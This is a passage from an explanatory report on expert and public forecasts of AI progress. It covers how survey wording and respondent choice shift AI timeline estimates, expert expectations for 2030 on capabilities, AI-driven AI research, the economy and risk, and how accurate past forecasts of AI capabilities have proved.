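The cause of the difference is unclear, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research. Part of the gap might arise because someone who has to name the year by which HLMI is 90% likely must accept, at least for the sake of the question, that it is coming, while someone asked for a probability for 2033 can write 0%.

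Surveys can still track changes in opinion, even though the level of a forecast depends heavily on the format. Even the fixed-year group's forecast of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so researchers' timelines did shorten.

The most extreme case is a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, cited in Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen an effect of this size only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair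 reason to doubt that ESPAI's respondents meant tiny numbers, but it doesn't show which format gets closer to what people believe.

### What LEAP asked about rapid progress

Bouchard raised that example in a dispute about LEAP's scenarios for 2030. The institute had reported the panel's predicted vote shares for slow, moderate and rapid progress as if they were probabilities (23% for rapid and 28% for slow).

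A blogger who writes as titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Three different questions had become mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The organisers asked for the percentage of the panel. But a footnote in their report described the question as being about the most common choice, and the main text presented the answers as if they were the likelihood of rapid progress.

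The answers differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. In an example adapted from titotal, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36% rather than 23%. If the organisers scored it by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely.

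If the organisers had asked how likely "rapid" was to be the most common choice, she would say 23% only if she trusted the panel completely. If she thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, she would say 28%.

It's even harder to work backwards from a published answer. If the same panellist had answered 23%, the real average, that would imply she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. But if she had expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 5% otherwise, the same answer would imply she gave rapid progress a 33% chance.

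Most panellists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread it. Since the report itself had mixed up the three versions, he is unlikely to be the only one. As titotal points out, we don't know which question the respondents thought they were answering, so it isn't clear what the 23% measures.

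By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and online announcement, but it still defended the question. It argued that the organisers can count the panel's votes, while nobody could score a direct forecast of rapid progress because people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Ezra Karger of the institute added that some experts might call progress rapid whatever happened, and that it's useful to have them forecast what their colleagues will say. He also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.

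titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but notes that only a handful of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general. A panellist who expects half of the votes to go to "rapid" might think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it. She might instead think that the panel will vote at random. One number can't separate these beliefs, so titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, even though nobody can score it, and adding questions about the panel's vote that the organisers can score. This seems better than the original, and the extra questions would take little time next to reading three pages of scenarios.

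Bouchard also objected that the scenarios left out very little progress. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. Respondents who expected less still had to forecast votes for the three scenarios, and calling that one "slow" might have raised their expectations. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. By November 2026, AI could finish some software tasks that take a person a week, so that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious. But the scenarios may still have influenced respondents' forecasts, and the organisers could measure this only by giving some respondents different scenarios.

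### Who answers

ESPAI's results could be badly off if the 85% of researchers who didn't respond in 2023 think differently from those who did. To check, the organisers looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

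These differences matter only if the groups make different forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between citations and expected dates for HLMI. But respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a higher response rate in Asia would probably have made the combined date a little earlier.

A comparison like this can miss people who decline to take part because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear AI will end humanity, and he objected that some asked respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received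 money from funders linked to effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She also noted that the organisers hadn't invited people from the main conferences on AI ethics.

In its FAQ, AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, so few people could have refused because of that topic. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median risk of extinction or a similar disaster of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

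This is good evidence that people like Dietterich didn't distort the results much, but it doesn't address Mitchell's point about the conferences. The organisers found similar opinions when they expanded from two venues to six, but all six were technical, so the results don't show what ethics researchers would have said. Most of the criticism was about the extinction questions, and it applies less to forecasts of when AI will be able to fold laundry.

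The choice of conference can affect the answer. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people in summer 2018 at two mainstream AI conferences and at a gathering on human-level AI that included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 45 came from the human-level AI event.

After adjusting for job, region and gender, the researchers found results implying that attendees of the human-level AI event expected a single AI system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do in a little under half the time the others did. The attendees were also more certain of their dates. This isn't surprising, because people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to go to a conference about it. But an organiser who recruits there can shorten the forecast about as much as by switching from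 fixed years to fixed probabilities.

The groups differed less on the nearest scenario, in which AI systems could collectively do half of all paid tasks. The attendees' timelines were about 31% shorter, a difference that wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.061). Different groups of experts may agree more about the next ten years than about the next fifty, which would be good news for five-year forecasting, but 45 people are too few to show this.

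LEAP's results also barely changed when the organisers reweighted the panel by field and by links to effective altruism. This is only weak evidence against a split between expert groups, because the four fields were already of roughly similar size, and halving the weight of the effective altruists, from 28% to 14%, would move an average by only 1.4 percentage points even if their forecasts were ten points higher than everyone else's.

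Members of the public can expect slower or faster progress than experts do. LEAP's public sample expected driverless cars to provide 12% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while its experts expected 20%, according to Wladawsky-Berger. In an older survey by Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, non-experts gave a median date of 2039 for human-level AI, while two groups of experts gave 2065 and 2061. But those non-experts were online readers of an article about an AI that had beaten professional poker players, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

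Zhang and colleagues tested whether individual researchers' views stay the same over time. They wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI survey a little over three years later, and could match 49 people's answers about HLMI. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The date for researchers as a whole hardly changed, from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in a new sample in 2019. The group's 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant, so it may be noise. If it was real, comparing the two surveys of different people missed a substantial change in individual views.

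### What a good question needs

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked for a five-year forecast. Their median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid human tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five years ended in 2023, but nobody can say whether the 40% forecast was right.

The survey defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, but it gave no list of them or rule for counting them. Suppose a clerk has ten tasks, one of which takes up 60% of her week. An AI system that can do the other nine can do 90% of her tasks, but only 40% of her work measured in hours. Respondents' estimates for 2018, then the present, were spread so widely that much of their disagreement about 2023 may have been about what AI could already do, or about what counts as a task.

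A better version would start by measuring what AI can do now. Researchers could draw 200 tasks at random from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and weight them by the hours people spend on them. They could test how many of the tasks an AI system can do at least as well as a typical worker and at no greater cost. Experts would see this year's result before forecasting the result of the same test in five years, so that they disagree only about progress and not about the starting point.

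The organisers should also vary the format at random, as ESPAI does. Before sending out the survey, they should ask a few people to explain in their own words what they are forecasting, which might well have caught LEAP's problem.

When two wordings seem equivalent, it would help to show some respondents both, because people seem to pay more attention to a definition when they can compare it with another. Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents an easier version of HLMI, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks, and got almost the same date as the 2016 survey, which required all tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about both 90% and 99% of tasks, and the median dates were 25 years apart. The definitions and samples also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but asking the same people about HLMI and FAOL could show whether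 they really believe in a 69-year gap.

Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to check, but found that they couldn't have all three at once. For their 2019 survey, they replaced ESPAI's "feasible" with "achieved and made public". This standard was stricter, but respondents still gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. The new wording makes the forecasts easier for outsiders to check, but it also makes them depend partly on what companies choose to build and announce.

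## What do experts now expect by about 2030?

The wording of a question and the choice of respondents can each move a forecast by many years, so a figure for 2030 means little unless readers know who gave it and when. The date matters especially now because AI has overtaken some recent forecasts within months. Many of the figures in this section come from LEAP, whose tenth wave ran from mid-June to early July 2026.

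### Capabilities

In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The panellists also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

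By November, models could finish some software tasks that take a person a working week, though probably not 80% of the time. The length of task they can complete at that rate has very likely passed 3.5 hours, and 2030 already looks like a late estimate for reaching eight hours.

A model reached the panel's 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, even sooner. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The test set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five, but no earlier model had solved more than one. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had expected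 at least 60%, or nine problems, by 2030.

In LEAP's survey of August and September 2025, 277 experts put the chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 at 20% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved with the help of AI. Events with a 20% chance do happen, so the proof doesn't show that the experts were wrong, but their estimate is now out of date.

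| Forecast | Group | Date asked | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance by 2030 that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | LEAP experts | Aug–Sep 2025 | **Overtaken** in November 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score of 14% in 2026 | LEAP experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | **Overtaken** soon after the survey closed |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score of 33% by the end of 2030 | LEAP experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | **Already reached**, soon after the survey closed |
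| 80% time horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | LEAP public sample | Apr–May 2026 | **Overtaken** on 8 May 2026 |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 or 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 | LEAP experts and superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Nearly reached on 8 May, very probably overtaken since |
| 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters) | LEAP | Apr–May 2026 | Open |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, presents the newest results from ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, but the answers date from 2024. AI Impacts sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 respondents had already brought forward their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years, to 2047, so researchers' forecasts have now moved earlier at least twice. The latest answers are about two years old, and METR's time horizon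 grows roughly tenfold in two years at its average rate since 2019, so many of the 1,580 would probably answer differently today.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) describes a general expectation that AI will improve across many specialised fields by 2028–2030, with disagreement about how much and how soon. Forecasting is difficult partly because capabilities can jump suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. The report also cites trend extrapolations in which AI reaches research-level performance across specialised sciences within a few years, as it already has in mathematics.

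*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These are shares of people and shouldn't be read as probabilities. Someone who thinks this is slightly more likely than not might count towards the 39% just as much as someone who is certain of it.

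An OpenAI survey had an even more lopsided result. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* reports that 250 people imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and nearly all expected AI to bring it sooner. That is a low bar, since "sooner" could mean saving a year or less.

### AI research done by AI

The largest revisions of autumn 2026 concern how much AI contributes to its own development. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories gave no date or probability. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace such research.

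On 5 November, METR published an investigation of one of these companies, Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

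METR also estimated that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, but called this a guess and stressed its uncertainty. If progress was 1.9 times as fast in total, AI alone would be making it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because the public version of the report omits the supporting evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the pace of AI progress would imply for the people doing the research. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted report. Capabilities depend on both the computing power used in training and how efficient the algorithms are. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the pace of progress.

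Improving algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which these two inputs matter equally, so that multiplying labour by *L* without adding computing power multiplies the rate of discovery by the square root of *L*. Labour must therefore increase four- to ninefold to make discoveries two to three times as fast. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal self-reports, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelvefold.

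The result depends heavily on the weight the model gives to labour. If that weight were one-third instead of one-half, doubling discoveries would take eight times the labour and tripling them would take 27 times. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Even so, Cotra considers METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the past couple of years, and thinks that, taken at face value, it implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

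The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

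METR's estimate had surprised them. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They then tried several ways of updating:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or judgement about what research to do, gives a date of July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's data on how many of its research tasks AI has automated gives late 2027.
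- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

These methods rely heavily on data from a single company, and several use the same METR estimate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. If that estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They acknowledge the modelling may contain errors but doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

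LEAP's experts were far more cautious in spring. Their medians imply about a 20% chance (80% × 25%) that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that artificial general intelligence exists. Lifland and colleagues give higher odds that a more demanding milestone will be reached more than a decade earlier. Part of the gap may come from LEAP's wording, since a majority might take years to agree. The panellists also answered about six months before METR's report.

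It's unclear how far the typical expert has moved since then. In LEAP's first wave, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. When 264 of the same experts and superforecasters answered again nine months later, the experts' average had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The prominent revisions come mostly from people who already expected fast progress. Todd is another example. He argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and now thinks his figures for the end of 2026 were too low (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

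### Use, work and the economy

In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030, with quartiles of 9% and 28%. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts also expected AI to consume 7% of US electricity and 15% of adults to use it daily for companionship by 2030.

The median expert expected AI to assist 8% of US work hours in 2027, which provides an earlier check on the work-hours forecast. A small play-money prediction market based on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, has shown nearly even odds that the figure will be above 10%.

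In late 2025, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. All three figures fall within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. But panellists who forecast similar numbers gave very different reasons. Some thought the building boom was a bubble, and others expected AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff.

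The same wave covered jobs at 15 leading technology companies. People with up to a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at these firms, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040. Some panellists attributed this to AI and others to the wider economy.

Experts also expected the value of leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030. They were very unsure even about the next year, giving a 25% chance of $13 million or less in 2026 and a 25% chance of $21 million or more, which is above their median forecast for 2030.

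In LEAP's tenth wave, panellists forecast how much US chatbot users would, on average, have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of about $450 for 2026, from both experts and superforecasters. Both groups expect $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Panellists pointed out that a minority of heavy users would pull the average up, so the typical user may value AI much less.

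Expectations about work were much higher in Anthropic's August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of the company's staff. On average, US adults with jobs expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, measured in hours, while staff expected 75%. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. LEAP's 18% is a forecast of the hours in which people will actually use AI, so it could be right even if AI becomes able to do far more.

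The researchers used an economic model to estimate the growth implied by each person's answers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median US adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. LEAP's median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, and only if AI progress is rapid. These economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past two decades.

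The growth estimate comes from a model applied to ordinary Americans' answers about their own work, so it doesn't show that they are more optimistic about growth than LEAP's experts. Someone who thinks AI could do a quarter of her job may not expect her employer to reorganise the work to take advantage of it.

Economists also disagree about such economic effects. In 2026, Karger and colleagues found that these differences accounted for more of the disagreement they measured than differing views on the pace of AI progress did. For example, suppose two economists agree that growth will be 4% a year if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 40%. Their growth forecasts will be close, at 2.4% and 2.8%. If they instead both give rapid progress a 30% chance and still expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects rapid progress to bring growth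 of 3% and the other 8%, their forecasts will differ more, at 2.3% and 3.8%.

The Anthropic survey seems to point the other way. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong among US workers and Anthropic's staff. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean the two groups have similar theories of the labour market but different experiences of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied growth.

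The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's researchers compared the public with people who build AI, while Karger and colleagues measured disagreement among experts. A belief about "time savings" also falls somewhere between a belief about capability and one about economic effects, since the savings depend on both the AI system and how people work with it.

Karger and colleagues also asked about policy. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported these but also wanted broader measures, including a job guarantee and universal basic income.

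### Risk and governance

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median forecast of the chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

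Experts gave much lower probabilities to a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The institute says rapid progress increases the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 (from 1% to 5%) and 2100 (from 2% to 10%), but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. That ratio may be unreliable, because the format of a question can greatly change answers about very small probabilities.

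Forecasts of cybercrime losses are easier to check, since the FBI publishes the losses that victims report to it each year. These came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expected them to more than double again by 2031, to $46 billion, even if AI progress through 2030 is slow. If progress is rapid, the median expert expected $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Many panellists expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase.

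In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. Its forecasts are for 2035 rather than 2030. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

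Of these experts, 46% expect that only a few actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expect that dozens of states and other groups will. CFR suggests that those who expect a few actors think progress will keep requiring huge amounts of computing power, while the others expect breakthroughs to make advanced AI cheap. An average of the two views would describe a future that few respondents expect.

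In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a preference rather than a forecast, but it is relevant to forecasts that assume no substantial slowdown, such as those of Lifland and colleagues.

The median expert and the median superforecaster on LEAP's panel both put the chance at 50% that, by 2030, safety concerns would lead the US, the UK or the EU to restrict an AI system's first release to the public. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Panellists who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new EU powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected it later argued that companies' voluntary restraint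 makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this towards the forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models.

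## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

By December 2026, only one large set of expert forecasts about AI's capabilities, from the first ESPAI survey in 2016, was old enough for a full five-year check. Most of the other forecasts with known outcomes covered only one to three years. A few had deadlines of 2028, 2030 or later, but their outcomes are known because AI has already done what they described.

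### The 2016 survey

Levermore (2023) scored the survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. He compared researchers' forecasts of what would be feasible within five and a half years of the survey with what had been publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after it. He allowed the extra year because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could build a system for it within a year.

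He judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He estimated from the median answers that researchers had expected about nine, so they were close on the overall pace. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew that 10 of the 32 tasks would become feasible, but not which ones, could have got the same score by giving every task a 31% chance. Nobody knew that in 2016, however. When Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests that researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, although he tried only one shuffle.

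His method made the forecasts less precise. If the median researcher gave a task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted this as 10% at five and a half years. Six tasks that he counted as 10% had become feasible: turning a photograph into a video, transcribing speech, writing good Python code, explaining moves in a game, and two kinds of question answering. These six account for over 70% of the total penalty. He counted folding laundry, winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds and mastering Atari games in 20 minutes as 50%, and none had become feasible.

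Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. These errors cancelled out, so the researchers' forecasts of the overall pace look accurate.

Some of his judgements were debatable, as he acknowledges. Three months after ChatGPT came out, he decided that AI still couldn't write a high-school essay that would get high marks. If he had decided that it could, the Brier score would have been 0.24. He also scored only the fixed-probability answers, since the earliest date in the fixed-year questions was 2026. Respondents who were asked the fixed-year questions sometimes expected slower progress. For AI writing a top-forty song within ten years, the median fixed-probability answer implied a 50% chance, but the median fixed-year answer was 27.5%.

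### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for this kind of judgement. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict progress on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by about ten percentage points, but slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures.

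The Forecasting Research Institute asked about MATH and MMLU again in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in AI and other fields. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

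By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
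| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. On the Olympiad question, both groups did far worse than a 50% guess would have. Superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, compared with 0.25 for the guess (lower is better).

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the other three outcomes between 2.2 and 3.5 times. These four outcomes aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get them all wrong. If the four amount to one test, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would give about 65 to 1.

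Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology because they expected more technological change than superforecasters did in both fields. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

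Many of the other questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Nearly everyone does well on such questions, which also brings the groups' overall scores closer together. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

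That result does not apply to AI benchmarks. A forecaster who predicted no change in MATH scores after October 2022 would have done very badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison covers all subjects together, and most of them had fewer surprises than AI did.

The tournament also has longer-term forecasts, which come due in 2030. In one, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

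### The 2023 survey's milestones for 2028

ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do several more tasks by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a large language model without human help, and creating a song that people can't distinguish from a popular musician's new work.

AI can very probably build the website already, since recent models can finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. Fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) looks feasible too, based on results from RE-Bench. This is a set of seven machine-learning research problems, one of which involves fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Epoch AI reports that the best AI system scored 1.13 by the end of 2025, on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. That result covers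 only five of the seven problems, and each problem comes with some starting code, so it isn't quite the same as the survey's task.

The song is harder to check because somebody would have to run a listening test, and the result would depend on the musician and on whether the listeners were devoted fans or had never heard of the musician.

Even if all three are feasible two years before the deadline, this doesn't show that the respondents were badly wrong. Three events that each have a 50% chance will all happen fairly often, especially when they depend on the same underlying technology. A proper check would cover all 39 tasks in the survey, including physical ones such as folding laundry. The respondents expected it to take 17 years before a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new home, and nobody can yet say whether that was too long.

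The longest forecasts give more reason to think respondents were too cautious about research. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years (by 2035), research and write such a paper within 19 years, and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish within 22 years (by 2045).

Researchers had already started to forecast earlier dates. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got an earlier date in 2023 and 11 got a later one. The average date became one year earlier. Since a year had also passed between the surveys, the average wait had shrunk by about two years.

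### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

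| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
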